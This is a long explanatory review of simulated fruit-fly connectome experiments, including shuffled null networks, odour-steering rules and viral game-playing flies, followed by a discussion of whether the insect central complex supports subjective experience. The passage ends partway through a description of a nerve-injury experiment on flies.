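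Minnick and colleagues tested this themselves in a smaller arena with three sources. Flies with disabled mushroom bodies reached none of them, and rewired flies reached an average of 0.10. When the researchers fixed the valence at 1.44, the flies with disabled mushroom bodies reached all three sources and the rewired flies averaged 2.55. Flies with the real wiring reached none when the valence was fixed at zero. The researchers acknowledge that these results do not show that the connectome computes the turn.

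They also recorded each fly's leg commands and replayed them without sensory input, from a starting position rotated by 30 degrees. On average, the replayed flies reached 2% of the food sources in an arena, while flies that started from the same position but could still sense their surroundings reached 94%. The flies therefore found food by responding to it rather than by following a lucky path. But the steering rule takes the odour directly from the arena, so this result does not show that the feedback has to pass through the connectome.

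The learning experiment depends on the same rule. The researchers weakened synapses from active Kenyon cells onto output neurons in six compartments of the mushroom bodies whenever a simulated dopamine signal was on, much as happens when a real fly learns that an odour predicts punishment. After six training episodes, the valence had fallen from 1.41 to −0.33, and none of 20 flies reached the food. But flies that received the dopamine signal without the odour also learned to avoid the odour, because most of their Kenyon cells were active all the time. In the version with the weakened antennal-lobe synapses, only flies that received the signal and the odour together avoided the odour, so they had learned to associate the two.

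Even then, the change in behaviour depended on how the researchers calculated the valence. When they added up the spikes of all the output neurons instead of subtracting those for avoidance, the valence could not become negative, and trained flies kept approaching the food. Subtracting is reasonable, because activating the two kinds of neuron has opposite effects in real flies. But the researchers built that information into the readout rather than getting it from the model's synapses.

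### Five ways to shuffle a connectome

A month later, Muñoz Arias ran both BANC and MaleCNS in simulated bodies, using NeuroMechFly for walking and flybody for flight. He used fixed rules, with no training, to connect sensors to sensory neurons, and motor neurons to joints. When a later experiment needed a behaviour that had not appeared, he added ordinary control software and labelled it as a stand-in.

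He also used more than one kind of null network. Scrambling a whole nervous system destroys almost everything, so it is not surprising if a behaviour disappears. A shuffle that preserves more of the organization can show which part of the wiring matters. His five kinds were:

| Name | What he shuffled | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Targets across the whole nervous system | Each neuron's outgoing connections, in number and size |
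| R1 | Targets within a broad class, such as nerve-cord interneurons on the left | Also, which classes connect |
| R2 | Targets within a cell type | Also, which cell types connect |
| R2seg | Targets within a cell type and leg segment | Also, which leg a connection belongs to |
| W | Synapse counts among each neuron's outputs | Exactly which neurons connect |

Muñoz Arias counted a behaviour as dependent on wiring at a given level if the real network gave a higher or lower result than every null network at that level. He usually built five null networks of each kind. If the wiring made no difference, the real network would be equally likely to take any of the six places in the ranking, so it would come first or last a third of the time. A single result is therefore weak evidence, and he looked for agreement between levels and between the two maps.

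Feeding clearly depends on the wiring. In both maps, sugar on the proboscis made it extend. MN9 stopped firing under R0 and R1 and almost stopped under W, but kept firing under R2. The pathway therefore needs the right cell types to be connected with roughly the right number of synapses, but it does not matter which individual neurons of a type receive the connections.

The legs also had a working reflex. When something pushed a joint, the leg's position sensors activated motor neurons that resisted the push. In MaleCNS, the joint then moved 73% as far as it did with its motors off, and in BANC it moved 88% as far. With most of the simulated motors he tested, the effect was stronger than in any R2 or W network, so the exact partners do seem to matter for this reflex. He also replaced the motors with simulated muscles, springs and electric motors, and the reflex still worked in 39 of 40 settings.

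The stepping rhythm that single legs produced with firing-rate equations also depended on the wiring. Shuffling the synapse counts almost abolished it. Shuffling targets within cell types weakened it, but much of it returned in the R2seg networks, where connections stayed with the correct leg. The rhythm seems to depend more on cell types and synapse counts than on exactly which neurons connect.

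In MaleCNS, a dark disc expanding on one side of the fly activated escape neurons on that side, and software monitoring these neurons signalled a take-off in all 16 runs of each of 12 versions of the test. BANC never produced the signal, probably in part because its left visual system is incomplete. The escape response also occurred in all ten R2 and W networks that Muñoz Arias tried, although he lists it among the results that need the real wiring. In some of the W networks, the software signalled take-off even when nothing was approaching. The response may need the right cell types to be connected, but there is little evidence that it depends on finer details of the wiring.

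Without extra software, the connectomes did not hold up the fly's body, which stayed as low as when its legs were limp. When all six legs were on the ground, the fly stepped with one or two at a time and tipped over. In the air, signals from the motor neurons could beat the wings, and descending neurons could change the fly's power and direction, but it tipped past 45 degrees within about a quarter of a second. It flew stably only with flybody's trained controller. Sugar under the feet makes real flies extend the proboscis, but neither connectome responded to it, because the route from the feet to MN9 is longer and much weaker than the route from the mouth.

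These failures don't prove that a fly's coordination comes from somewhere other than its nervous system. Synapse counts are only a rough guide to the strength of connections, and the model lacks neuromodulators and most gap junctions. The simulated body may also contribute to the failures. In flight it loses half its rotation within about half a wingbeat, whereas a real fly takes about two wingbeats, and this changes what a controller has to do.

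### The number behind the navigation

Muñoz Arias also rebuilt Minnick and colleagues' odour navigation experiment from their description. With BANC's real wiring, his flies reached 22.8 of 32 sources, compared with 30.25 in the original. This missed the standard he had set in advance for a faithful copy, but shuffling and disabling the mushroom bodies had the same effects as in the original. He then reran the experiment with the valence fixed at 1, instead of the 1.50 that the real wiring produced in his version.

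| Sources reached, of 32 | Real wiring | R0 shuffle | Mushroom bodies disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valence from the network | 22.8 | 6.2 | 2.7 |
| Valence fixed at 1 | 23.5 | 22.9 | 24.8 |

When he held the valence fixed, flies with scrambled wiring found food as well as flies with intact wiring. When he instead switched off the steering rule, flies with the real wiring reached 1.9 food sources, the same as a random walk, although their networks still produced a normal valence. The flies were therefore finding food because of the steering rule, and shuffling the wiring had stopped them by changing the valence, which controlled how strongly the rule acted.

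The shuffled flies show that the real wiring produces a large positive valence and that most random wiring does not. This is a real result about the mushroom bodies, but Muñoz Arias concludes that such a test is "only as specific as the interface it runs through". It cannot reveal a navigation circuit, because any other network that produced the same valence would steer equally well.

In MaleCNS, an even clearer example, the shuffled flies did better than the intact ones, reaching 23.6 sources against 19.7. Muñoz Arias had rescaled the valence separately for each network, which kept it high after shuffling. The result might have been different with the fixed scale that Minnick and colleagues used for BANC, so whether the wiring appears to matter can depend on how the valence is scaled.

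His own interface, which has no odour rule and steers through a few descending neurons, produced little navigation. Flies reached 5.0 sources with BANC and 3.9 with MaleCNS. Replaying their movements without sensory feedback reached about as many sources, so they were not following the smell. The simulated odour may be partly responsible, because it differed by less than 1% between the two antennae when the source was 15 millimetres away.

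This criticism does not apply to the tests outside the body. When sugar neurons activate MN9 in the real network but not in a rewired one, no steering rule comes between the wiring and the result. The same is true of the leg reflex, where motor neurons act on the joint through fixed rules that contain no information about which way the joint should move.

Both studies are recent preprints. Muñoz Arias is the sole author of his, and an AI coding assistant wrote most of its simulation and analysis code, which he checked against other software. He also had to fill gaps in the published description for his rebuild, including the layout of the arenas. But Minnick and colleagues had already restored navigation in rewired flies by fixing the valence, so his main conclusion does not depend on the rebuild alone.

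### The game-playing flies of September 2026

The simulated flies that spread online in September 2026 had been tested much less. Google and the Janelia Research Campus announced MaleCNS on 3 September. Within days, programmers had connected it to the video games Doom and Super Mario 64, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Business Standard's *From dancing to playing poker* (2026) describes others who had virtual flies park a car, solve a Rubik's Cube and dance to "YMCA". Arie Matsliah, a Princeton researcher quoted there, notes that the map appeared just as AI coding tools had made it possible to build such simulations with a few prompts.

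Mineault looked at how these programs worked. The maker of a simulated fly that played the rhythm game Beat Saber said it was overtrained on a single song and could not play others. The fly made little use of what was on the screen, so it had probably learned a sequence of movements for that song. Other projects trained a flexible program to convert the connectome's activity into moves, or adjusted the model by sending errors back through the connectome. In such cases, Mineault writes, "the connectome is beside the point".

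A flexible program on top of a connectome works much like the decoder in the digital sphinx. It can learn to press the right buttons using almost any network whose activity changes with the game. To test whether the fly's wiring helped, a programmer could shuffle the connectome, repeat the training and compare the scores. Even if the real wiring scored higher, it might have improved a skill that other networks could also learn, as in FlyGM.

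Some of the flies showed no skill that needs explaining. In the video of Super Mario 64, Mario repeatedly jumps and bumps into a wall. The Doom project, by the software engineer Alex Wormuth, was more ambitious because it tried to make the fly learn through its own mushroom bodies. In a post reproduced by Gizmodo (2026), Wormuth explains that each frame of the game stimulates sensory neurons and that the resulting activity controls the player. When the player takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine neurons. According to the Russian gaming site Playground.ru's *Муху-дрозофилу научили играть в DOOM*, this changes the strength of nearly 4,200 connections onto one type of mushroom body output neuron.

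In a New York Times article that Business Standard republished, Wormuth says the fly has killed an enemy, but he does not think it has learned to do so in order to win. Playground.ru reports that an earlier version failed tests of simple conditioning. The experiments by Minnick and colleagues suggest checking whether most of the model's Kenyon cells are active whatever is on the screen. If they are, the dopamine signal will change the same synapses each time, and the fly cannot learn which situations are dangerous.

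## Does the insect central complex do what supports experience in vertebrates?

The best-known argument that real insects have subjective experience begins with the human brain. The biologist Andrew Barron and the philosopher Colin Klein put it forward in *What insects can tell us about the origins of consciousness* (2016). It has four steps:

1. In humans and other vertebrates, the capacity for experience depends on the midbrain and nearby structures, and the cerebral cortex is not necessary for it.
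2. These structures support experience because they build a unified model of the animal in its surroundings, centred on the animal and weighted by its needs.
3. The insect brain builds the same kind of model.
4. Insects therefore also have the capacity for experience.

The midbrain is an ancient structure at the top of the brainstem, while the cortex is the brain's folded outer layer, which is especially large in humans. Neurologists could in principle establish step 1 without studying insects, and fly biologists could establish step 3 without taking a view on consciousness. Step 2 is needed to link them, because if the human midbrain supports experience for some reason other than the model it builds, an insect could build the same model without experiencing anything.

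### Is the midbrain enough in humans?

Steps 1 and 2 come from the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker. His paper *The liabilities of mobility* (2005) starts with a problem that any moving animal with eyes has to solve. When you turn your head, the image on your retina sweeps sideways, but the room appears to stay still. Your brain has to separate the motion you caused from motion in the world. Biologists call this the reafference problem. You are aware of the stable room but not of the calculations behind it. Merker takes this contrast as a clue to what consciousness is for, and proposes that it gives a moving animal a stable world in which to act.

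Merker (2007) developed the idea in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex*. An animal has to decide what to aim for, what to do and which need to satisfy, and each decision depends on the others. A thirsty animal close to food but far from water may do better to eat first. Merker argues that a brain makes such decisions best when one system brings together the relevant information, and he places that system in the upper brainstem.

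*Insects have the capacity for subjective experience* (Klein and Barron, 2016) describes what each part of this system does. The superior colliculus, in the roof of the midbrain, combines signals from vision, hearing and touch with signals about the position of the eyes and body, so it can make a single correction for the animal's own movement that covers all three senses. The hypothalamus and neighbouring areas track the body's needs. The basal ganglia resolve the competition between possible actions, selecting one to control the body.

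Some of Merker's evidence comes from animals whose cortex had been removed. Rats that lost it soon after birth could still climb, groom, play and swim as adults, and females raised pups, though less skilfully than normal rats. Cats that lost theirs in infancy found their way around by sight and touch and could learn to tell visual patterns apart.

He also studied children with hydranencephaly, who are born with most of the cortex missing. He read thousands of emails between their carers and met five of the children. *The search for invertebrate consciousness* (Birch, 2020) reports that the children turned towards things around them, seemed to recognize people, and responded with apparent emotion to familiar people, such as their siblings. Science News' *Consciousness in the Raw* reports that some learned to switch on a toy.

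Klein and Barron add evidence from adults that damage to the midbrain can end experience altogether. Damage to the cortex can remove whole categories of experience, such as colour, but they find no part of the cortex whose loss reliably ends all experience. Many general anaesthetics also act mainly below the cortex, and patients wake when subcortical activity resumes.

The biologist Brian Key and his colleagues reject this reading in *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* (Key, Zalucki and Brown, 2021). According to them, the consensus in neuroscience is that human experience requires the cortex. They point out that rodents and monkeys without a superior colliculus lose little of their visual awareness, whereas people with damage to the primary visual cortex go blind. Damage to certain other areas of the cortex leaves people able to see but impairs their experience of colour.

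Replying to earlier critics in *Insect consciousness*, Klein and Barron (2016) distinguish the capacity for experience from its contents. They accept that the cortex supplies much of what humans are aware of, so losing the visual cortex should remove visual contents. They claim only that the capacity to be aware of anything at all depends on structures below the cortex.

This reply accounts for blindness in people who have lost the visual cortex, but it makes step 1 very hard to test. These people can report that they still experience sounds and touch, but the rest of their cortex still works. A clean test would require a report of experience from someone with no functioning cortex, who could not speak.

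The distinction also does not fully answer the finding about the colliculus. That finding does not refute step 1, because other parts of Merker's system might sustain experience without the colliculus. But Barron and Klein match the insect central complex to the colliculus, and if a monkey can see well without a colliculus, the central complex's resemblance to one is a poor reason to credit it with experience. Key and colleagues, however, can judge a monkey's visual awareness only from its behaviour, and elsewhere in the same paper they warn against inferring experience from behaviour.

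Critics also dispute the evidence from the children. Most children with hydranencephaly keep some cortex, and the amount varies. Key and colleagues object that Merker recorded his impressions of the five children without analysing scans of their brains or systematically testing their senses, so the remaining cortex might account for what they could do. Birch adds that even if a child had no cortex at all, turning towards a familiar face would not prove that the child had experiences. This behaviour normally goes along with experience in a healthy child, but it may not in a child with a very different brain.

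A further problem is blindsight, in which people with damage to the primary visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet do better than chance when asked to guess what is there. Their midbrain is intact, so if we believe their reports, a working midbrain can guide visual behaviour without visual experience. Klein and Barron answer that researchers still disagree about whether some of these patients have faint or unusual experiences. They also stay neutral on whether the human midbrain can produce any visual experience by itself.

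The evidence from anaesthesia is also ambiguous. Barron and Klein rely on a brain-imaging study of people waking up, in which midbrain activity returned early, but so did activity in the anterior cingulate cortex. Klein and Barron reply that the researchers described the cortical activity as minimal. Birch accepts that it was minimal, but says that a study can show consciousness without cortical activity only if there is no cortical activity. The researchers also counted people as conscious when they opened their eyes on command, but unconscious people sometimes respond to simple commands.

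Jon Mallatt and Todd Feinberg, who are mostly sympathetic to Barron and Klein, suggest that experience may have first arisen in structures below the cortex, and that in mammals the cortex later took over some of their work. If so, blindness in humans after damage to the visual cortex would be weak evidence about flies, which never had a cortex. This would answer Key's objection, but it would also weaken the argument from humans. If the human midbrain has given up part of its old role, studying it is no longer a good way to find out what that role was.

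Klein and Barron concede that the available evidence is not enough to settle whether the cortex is essential. Step 1 is a serious hypothesis, but almost all of its direct support comes from subjects who cannot report what they feel.

### What insects have in place of a midbrain

Insects have no midbrain, and their brains look nothing like ours. Barron and Klein therefore compare what the parts do. They match the vertebrate system described above with the insect brain as a whole:

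| Job | Vertebrates | Insects |
|---|---|---|
| Locating the moving body among the things around it | Superior colliculus | Central complex |
| Tracking the body's needs | Hypothalamus and associated areas | Small clusters of neurons that release neuromodulators |
| Learning what matters from experience | Several areas of the midbrain and basal ganglia | Mushroom bodies |
| Settling the competition between actions | Basal ganglia | Protocerebrum, a large region that links the others |

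Merker had left insects out in 2007, relying on an older description of the insect nervous system in which the head collects sensory information and the ganglia along the body choose actions locally. Klein and Barron call this description outdated, because a small, chemically specific lesion near the central complex can leave an insect unable to start any voluntary movement. Merker (2016), in *Insects join the consciousness fray*, agreed that their review helps correct the impression that insects behave without central integration.

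Others doubt that an insect has enough neurons to support experience. A honey bee has fewer than a million, compared with 68 million in a mouse and 86 billion in a human. Klein and Barron think that a brain's organization matters, and that the number of neurons matters only if it limits that organization. The human nucleus accumbens, which helps process reward, is larger than an entire bee brain, but a bee does a comparable job with a few widely branching neurons. This example is a good reply to the claim that a small brain cannot carry out the functions in the table, but a weaker reply to someone who thinks that experience needs a large network for some other reason.

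### A compass made of neurons

Biologists understand the central complex better than anything else in the table. Seelig and Jayaraman (2015), in *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration*, recorded its activity in a walking fly. The fly walked on a floating ball surrounded by a screen, with its head held still under a microscope. When it tried to turn, the picture on the screen rotated the other way, as real surroundings would appear to. As the fly walked, they used the microscope to measure calcium in neurons whose branches form a ring.

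At any moment, the neurons in one part of the ring were active and the rest were fairly quiet. As the fly turned, this bump of activity moved around the ring, tracking the fly's direction relative to the landmark on the screen. In the dark, the bump stayed in place while the fly stood still and moved when the fly turned, though errors built up over time. The ring therefore keeps a record of which way the fly is facing, even without visual cues.

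Six years later, Hulse, Haberkern and colleagues (2021), in *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex*, traced the circuits behind this compass in a partial map of a female fly's brain. Together with recordings, their analysis suggests that the central complex steers the fly as follows:

1. The ring holds the heading. Connections within the circuit keep neighbouring neurons active together and suppress those further away, so the ring settles on one bump. Theorists call a network of this kind a ring attractor.
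2. Turning shifts the bump. Two further groups of neurons, one for each direction of turn, receive a copy of the bump and send it back to the ring one place further along. A turn to the left strengthens one group and a turn to the right strengthens the other, so the bump moves in the corresponding direction.
3. Visual cues correct it. Other neurons respond to landmarks and other cues, such as the position of the sun, and inhibit the parts of the ring that do not fit what the fly can see. The strength of these connections changes with experience, so the fly can learn the layout of a new place.
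4. Another part of the central complex compares the heading with a goal. The PFL3 output neurons appear to do this in two groups, one that promotes left turns and one that promotes right turns.

A simplified calculation shows how the comparison can produce a turn. Let Δ be the angle from the fly's heading to its goal, counted as positive if the goal lies to the right. The wiring gives the two PFL3 groups copies of the heading that are rotated by an angle *φ* in opposite directions. The right-turn group therefore responds most when the goal lies *φ* to the right, and the left-turn group when it lies *φ* to the left. If each response follows a cosine curve, the difference between them is

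cos(Δ − *φ*) − cos(Δ + *φ*) = 2 sin *φ* sin Δ

When the fly faces its goal, Δ is zero, the two groups cancel out and the fly walks straight. If *φ* is 60 degrees, a goal 30 degrees to the right gives 0.87, and the fly turns right. A goal 90 degrees to the right gives 1.73, and the fly turns more strongly. When the fly faces directly away from the goal, the groups cancel out again, but even a slight deviation to either side starts a turn toward the goal.

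This circuit clearly handles part of the reafference problem, since it uses the fly's own turning to update its estimate of the fly's heading. It is less clear that it does what the superior colliculus does. The colliculus contains maps of where things are around the animal, so it can direct the eyes or a hand to any of them. The bump gives only one angle, which makes it more like the signal in mammalian head-direction cells, Seelig and Jayaraman's comparison, than like a map of objects.

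Elsewhere in the central complex, Hulse and colleagues found circuits that look suitable for calculating distances and directions travelled, and many pathways by which hunger, sleep and other internal states could influence what the fly does. Experiments on other insects have found signals in the central complex about moving objects and, in cockroaches, about touch and body position. But some of the evidence for a unified model of the world comes from bees, ants, crickets and cockroaches, and a simulated fly can only inherit what a fly has. The fly recordings support step 3 best for heading and steering.

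### From a map to a list of values

Barron and Klein's 2016 argument depends heavily on the resemblance between parts of the insect brain and parts of the vertebrate brain. Klein and Barron (2025), in *Phenomenal interface theory*, rebuild it around the problem of choosing the next action, which both kinds of brain have to solve.

A bee looking for food can collect nectar or pollen, and which is better depends on her own hunger and what the colony lacks. Flying uses energy, predators may hide in the flowers, and each flight changes which flowers she can reach next. Most of the reward arrives only when she gets home, long after the decisions that led to it.

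Klein and Barron describe this as a nonlinear multi-objective Markov decision process. In a Markov decision process, the animal is in some state *s*, takes an action *a*, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on *s* and *a*. The expected total reward from taking that action and then continuing is its Q-value, *Q*(*s*, *a*). When the animal has several objectives, the Q-value is a list with one number for each:

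***Q***(*s*, *a*) = (*Q*<sub>nectar</sub>, *Q*<sub>pollen</sub>, *Q*<sub>safety</sub>, …)

"Nonlinear" means the animal cannot always find the best action by giving each objective a weight and adding up the results. Suppose a bee can visit only one of three patches on a trip. The first offers 10 units of nectar and no pollen, the second offers 10 units of pollen and no nectar, and the third offers 4 of each. The colony urgently needs at least 3 of each. Let the weight on nectar be *w* and the weight on pollen be 1 − *w*. The patches then score 10*w*, 10(1 − *w*) and 4. Whatever *w* is, one of the first two patches scores at least 5, so a bee that used a weighted sum would never choose the third patch, even though only that patch meets both needs.

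Klein and Barron divide the bee's task into three parts: estimating a list of values for each possible action, choosing between the actions, and learning from the result. Their theory ties experience to the first part, which is difficult because the information comes in incompatible forms. Vision gives positions on the eye, hunger is a chemical state of the body, memory holds the past value of a smell, and the muscles work in terms of joints. The brain has to convert these into a common framework before it can estimate what any action is worth. Klein and Barron call the system that does this a phenomenal interface.

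In insects, they identify the interface with the central complex and the mushroom bodies working together. The central complex supplies spatial information, and the mushroom bodies supply learned value, through the kind of dopamine-driven learning that Minnick and colleagues imitated in their model. Pathways from the mushroom bodies to the central complex let this value influence whether the fly turns towards the source or away from it.

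The value also depends on the fly's current state. Neurons that release dopamine and related chemicals adjust the mushroom bodies so that signs of food attract a hungry fly but not a fed one, and flies learn about food only when they are hungry. These findings come from *Drosophila*, so they bear directly on the species being simulated. The proposal that mushroom bodies can learn long sequences of actions with a reward only at the end has weaker support, because it comes from theoretical work on what gap junctions between their neurons could do.

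Klein and Barron connect this system to experience through two features. It represents the world from the animal's position, and it presents things as good or bad for that animal at that moment. They call the spatial part a *de hinc* representation, from the Latin for "from here". A fly can have one without a concept of itself or a detailed inner picture of its surroundings. The difference between a heading bump and a map in the colliculus is therefore less of a problem than it was for the 2016 argument.

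However, the new theory gives little independent support to the conclusion that insects are conscious. Klein and Barron say they begin by assuming that activity in certain kinds of structure is sufficient for consciousness, and then try to describe what those structures do. They compare this approach to that of the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan, who assumed that chromosomes were involved in inheritance and worked out why some genes are inherited together, long before anyone knew how chromosomes carry genes. Morgan could check his assumption against the traits of offspring in breeding experiments, but there is no comparable way to check which animals have experience. A reader who rejects the starting assumption can accept everything in the theory about how bees choose flowers and still deny that bees feel anything.

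### Why worms do not qualify

The same theory excludes the nematode *C. elegans*, although its nervous system is centralized and its behaviour changes with hunger and learning. Klein and Barron excluded it in 2016 because it lacks spatial senses. A worm can detect that a chemical is getting stronger, but it cannot locate objects around it or work out where they are relative to each other. It can link two signals that occur together, but it can do little more. Hungry worms move more and disperse at random, whereas a hungry ant or bee returns to a place where it has found food before.

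Klein and Barron now give more importance to how the worm combines its needs. Its drives mostly operate in parallel and inhibit each other, without being converted into the common framework that Klein and Barron's theory requires. They add that weighing drives in parallel amounts to a weighted sum, which cannot solve the kind of problem the bee faced with the three patches.

The argument from spatial senses is the more convincing of the two. Mutual inhibition between drives is often highly nonlinear, not a weighted sum. When hunger is strong enough to suppress the drive to escape, a small change in hunger can switch the animal from one behaviour to another. Such a circuit may still be unable to solve the bee's problem, but that needs a separate argument. The lack of spatial senses directly rules out the "from here" representation. On either account, even a perfect copy of a worm would have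 no experience to inherit.

Klein and Barron also exclude box jellyfish, which hunt using eyes with lenses. Each of a jellyfish's sense organs adjusts the nearby muscles, and no central system brings the information together. Klein and Barron exclude the worm for a different reason, since its nervous system is centralized. The theory therefore attributes experience to only some animals with neurons.

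### What a function can prove

Several commentators on the 2016 argument see no reason to conclude that insects feel anything, even if insects do everything the theory requires. Shelley Adamo, who studies insect behaviour, accepts that a bee needs some model of its own moving body to find food and get home, but she objects to calling that ability consciousness. Holk Cruse and Malte Schilling, who design controllers for insect-like walking robots, also doubt that the functions in question are sufficient. The philosopher Sean Allen-Hermanson asks why bees could not be "natural zombies", animals that do all these things without any awareness. According to Birch, supporters of this line of argument often add that engineers could build a robot with the same abilities and nobody would think it conscious.

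Klein and Barron think part of this disagreement is a general dispute about consciousness that also arises for humans. They expect the apparent gap between function and experience to disappear as science develops better concepts, as the apparent need for a life force did. They suspect another part comes from a rule the psychologist Lloyd Morgan proposed in the 1890s. Morgan advised against explaining an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process if a lower one is enough. Klein and Barron point out that this rule counts against insect experience only if experience is a higher process, and they think experience is an old and widespread process.

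Fitch, Allen and Roskies (2025) defend functional theories with a related point in *The evolutionary functions of consciousness*. If experience evolved because it helps animals do something, then an animal without it could not do that thing in the same way, so a perfect zombie is impossible. This shows that experience could have a function, but not what the function is. Adamo can agree that experience is useful and still deny that a bee needs it to steer.

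The robot example is a more serious problem for Klein and Barron, who changed their position in 2025 to address it. They use *π* for the process by which a phenomenal interface turns its inputs into values for actions. In their view, a system must carry out *π* itself to be conscious, and producing similar results by another method is not enough. A robot vacuum cleaner can map a room and correct for its own movement without carrying out *π*. They leave open whether a nonliving system could carry it out.

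This is a reasonable way to exclude the vacuum cleaner, but it creates a difficulty for step 3, because Klein and Barron also describe *π* as unknown. They claim that the vertebrate midbrain and the insect central complex both carry out *π*, using very different circuits. Until someone can specify *π*, it is hard to say why the fly counts as carrying it out despite its different circuits and the vacuum cleaner does not.

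### How similar is similar enough?

Key raised a version of this problem in a 2016 commentary. Comparing neural mechanisms is a sound method, he argues, but it works better for related species whose brains develop in similar ways. A biologist who compares a human with a monkey can assume that most of the unknown properties of their brains are alike. The last common ancestor of humans and flies lived more than half a billion years ago, so a comparison between them can rely only on properties that someone has checked. Klein and Barron mention a proposal that would help, that the central complex and the basal ganglia descend from the same ancestral structure, but they regard it as unsettled. Even if it is correct, it would link the central complex to the basal ganglia and not to the colliculus, the structure they compare it with.

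Overgaard (2021), in *Insect Consciousness*, objects that Barron and Klein treat the location of consciousness in the human brain as settled and then assume that anything with similar functions must also be conscious. He rejects this inference from a disputed brain region in one species to a different brain region in another. But he thinks the same mental state can probably occur in very different physical systems, in which case insects are quite likely to be conscious.

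Birch uses what he calls the dilemma of demandingness to explain why this problem is hard to avoid. We have good evidence that a healthy human brain is sufficient for experience, because people with such brains can report what they feel. But a theory that applies to insects must require less than a full human brain. Each time a theorist removes a requirement, more animals qualify, but the evidence from humans that the remaining requirements are sufficient gets weaker.

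Phenomenal interface theory drops the 2016 argument's requirement for a detailed map of the surroundings, which makes it easier for the central complex to qualify. But the human cases Klein and Barron rely on are people whose midbrains contain such maps, so those cases cannot show that a heading, a goal and a set of learned values would be enough without them.

Key and colleagues agree with Klein and Barron that the comparison should be between computations, whatever the brain regions look like, but they propose a different computation. They argue that experience requires the brain to monitor its own sensory processing in at least two stages. One circuit predicts the output of a sensory pathway, and a second predicts the output of the first, using information from the rest of the brain. They find no such arrangement in the fly's pathways for harmful stimuli and conclude that flies do not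 feel pain, though they acknowledge that their model may be deficient and that knowledge of the insect nervous system is incomplete. Klein and Barron had already answered an earlier version of this proposal. They argued that insects meet the requirement if monitoring just means that later stages summarize earlier ones and send signals back to them, and that Key needs to specify anything more it involves.

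Both sides expect more detailed studies of neural circuits to help, and Klein and Barron mention connectomes and computer models. Such studies could show whether the central complex and the mushroom bodies produce separate values for several objectives, or whether a fly uses a simpler rule that leads to the same behavior in most situations. A researcher could test this by giving flies a choice like the one between the three patches and recording from the neurons that carry learned value to the central complex. The result would bear on step 3, but the evidence for step 1 would still have to come from humans.

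## What do insect behaviour and other theories of consciousness add?

Researchers can also look for signs of experience in insect behaviour, without first deciding which part of the brain would produce that experience. Birch discusses a rule for this from the philosopher Michael Tye. If pain makes people react to a harmful stimulus in a certain way, and an animal reacts in the same way, Tye thinks we should assume that the animal feels pain too, unless we have reason to think its reaction has a different cause.

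People learn to avoid things that have harmed them, but so do worms with 302 neurons and rat spinal cords that researchers have disconnected from the brain. Birch doesn't rule out experience in either case, but he thinks it would be credulous to infer it from the learning alone. How strongly an experiment on insects supports experience therefore depends on what else could explain the result.

### Flies under a moving shadow

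Gibson and colleagues (2015), in *Behavioral responses to a repetitive visual threat stimulus express a persistent state*, tested whether fruit flies enter a lasting state that resembles fear. They kept flies in a closed arena and repeatedly passed a dark paddle overhead to imitate a predator's shadow. The flies ran faster, hopped and occasionally froze, and the response grew with the number of shadows. Flies that were feeding left the food and stayed away longer the more shadows they had seen.

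Caltech's *Do Fruit Flies Have Emotions?* reports that a passing shadow could affect flies' behaviour for minutes, whereas a simple reflex would end soon after the shadow had passed. The researchers were looking for what they call emotion primitives, general properties that different emotions share, such as growing with the threat, outlasting it and interrupting other activities. Their definition deliberately leaves out feelings, and William Gibson, the first author, says the work cannot show whether flies have any.

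The researchers' own model explains the results without mentioning feelings. It assumes an internal state that works as a leaky integrator, which means that it adds up the shadows and gradually forgets them. In the simplest version, each shadow raises a level of alarm *A* by 1, and between shadows the level decays:

d*A*/d*t* = −*A*/*τ*

If the fly returns to its food when *A* falls below a threshold *θ*, it stays away for *τ* ln(*A*<sub>0</sub>/*θ*) seconds, where *A*<sub>0</sub> is the level just after the last shadow. With invented values of 5 seconds for *τ* and 0.5 for *θ*, and shadows one second apart, two shadows keep the fly away for 6.5 seconds and ten keep it away for 11.3. A single leaky integrate-and-fire model neuron sums its inputs in much the same way, so this behaviour requires only a very simple mechanism.

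A single number probably can't fully describe a real fly's state of alarm. Flies under threat more strongly avoid things they see, and *Threat gates visual aversion via theta activity in Tachykinergic neurons* (2023) links this behaviour to particular neurons that release the neuropeptide tachykinin. But a more detailed mechanism is not in itself better evidence of experience.

### Attention and sleep in the fly's brain

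Some researchers compare brain activity instead of behaviour. *The exploration of consciousness in insects* (Chittka, Skeels and colleagues, 2025) reviews recordings from flies looking at new objects. While a fly attends to an object, activity in its central complex rises and falls 20 to 30 times a second. Awake people show a rhythm of about 30 cycles a second, which neuroscientists associate with attention and sensory awareness.

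Flies also have two kinds of sleep, active and quiet. Bruno van Swinderen's group found that rhythmic brain activity continues during active sleep and drops during quiet sleep. Different groups of neurons are active in the two stages. In people, most dreams occur in REM sleep, when activity in the cortex resembles that of waking. Van Swinderen and his colleagues propose that active sleep maintains the fly's ability to predict what it will sense next, and REM sleep may do something similar in mammals.

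The attention rhythm and one of the sleep rhythms were both found in the central complex, so this evidence is not fully independent of that region. It relies on a resemblance between rhythms rather than on the midbrain argument, but a rhythm could help groups of neurons work together whether or not the animal experiences anything. The sleep stages of honeybees and humans also don't match neatly. A smell presented during a honeybee's deepest sleep strengthens its memories of the previous day, whereas Chittka and colleagues link this kind of strengthening to REM sleep in humans.

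Chittka and colleagues describe a more informative test, which uses two kinds of surprise. The first occurs when a person hears the same tone several times and then a different one. The brain produces a distinctive response, even if the person is unconscious. The second occurs when a person has repeatedly heard the pattern CCCA and then hears CCCC. The last note is the same as the three before it, so it is surprising only to a brain that has learned the whole pattern. In people, the response to this second kind is linked to conscious awareness. Researchers have found that flies respond to the first kind when one flash of light in a series has a different colour, but they have not yet tested flies with the second.

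### Flies that jump at harmless heat

In *Nerve injury drives a heightened state of vigilance and neuropathic sensitization* (2019), Khuong, Wang and colleagues cut off the right middle leg of week-old flies. They then put the flies on a plate warmed in steps from 25 °C to 42 °C and counted how often they jumped. They tested nine groups of ten flies. Uninjured flies rarely jumped at 38 °C, which does not harm them, but jumped about three times a minute at 42 °C, which can kill them.

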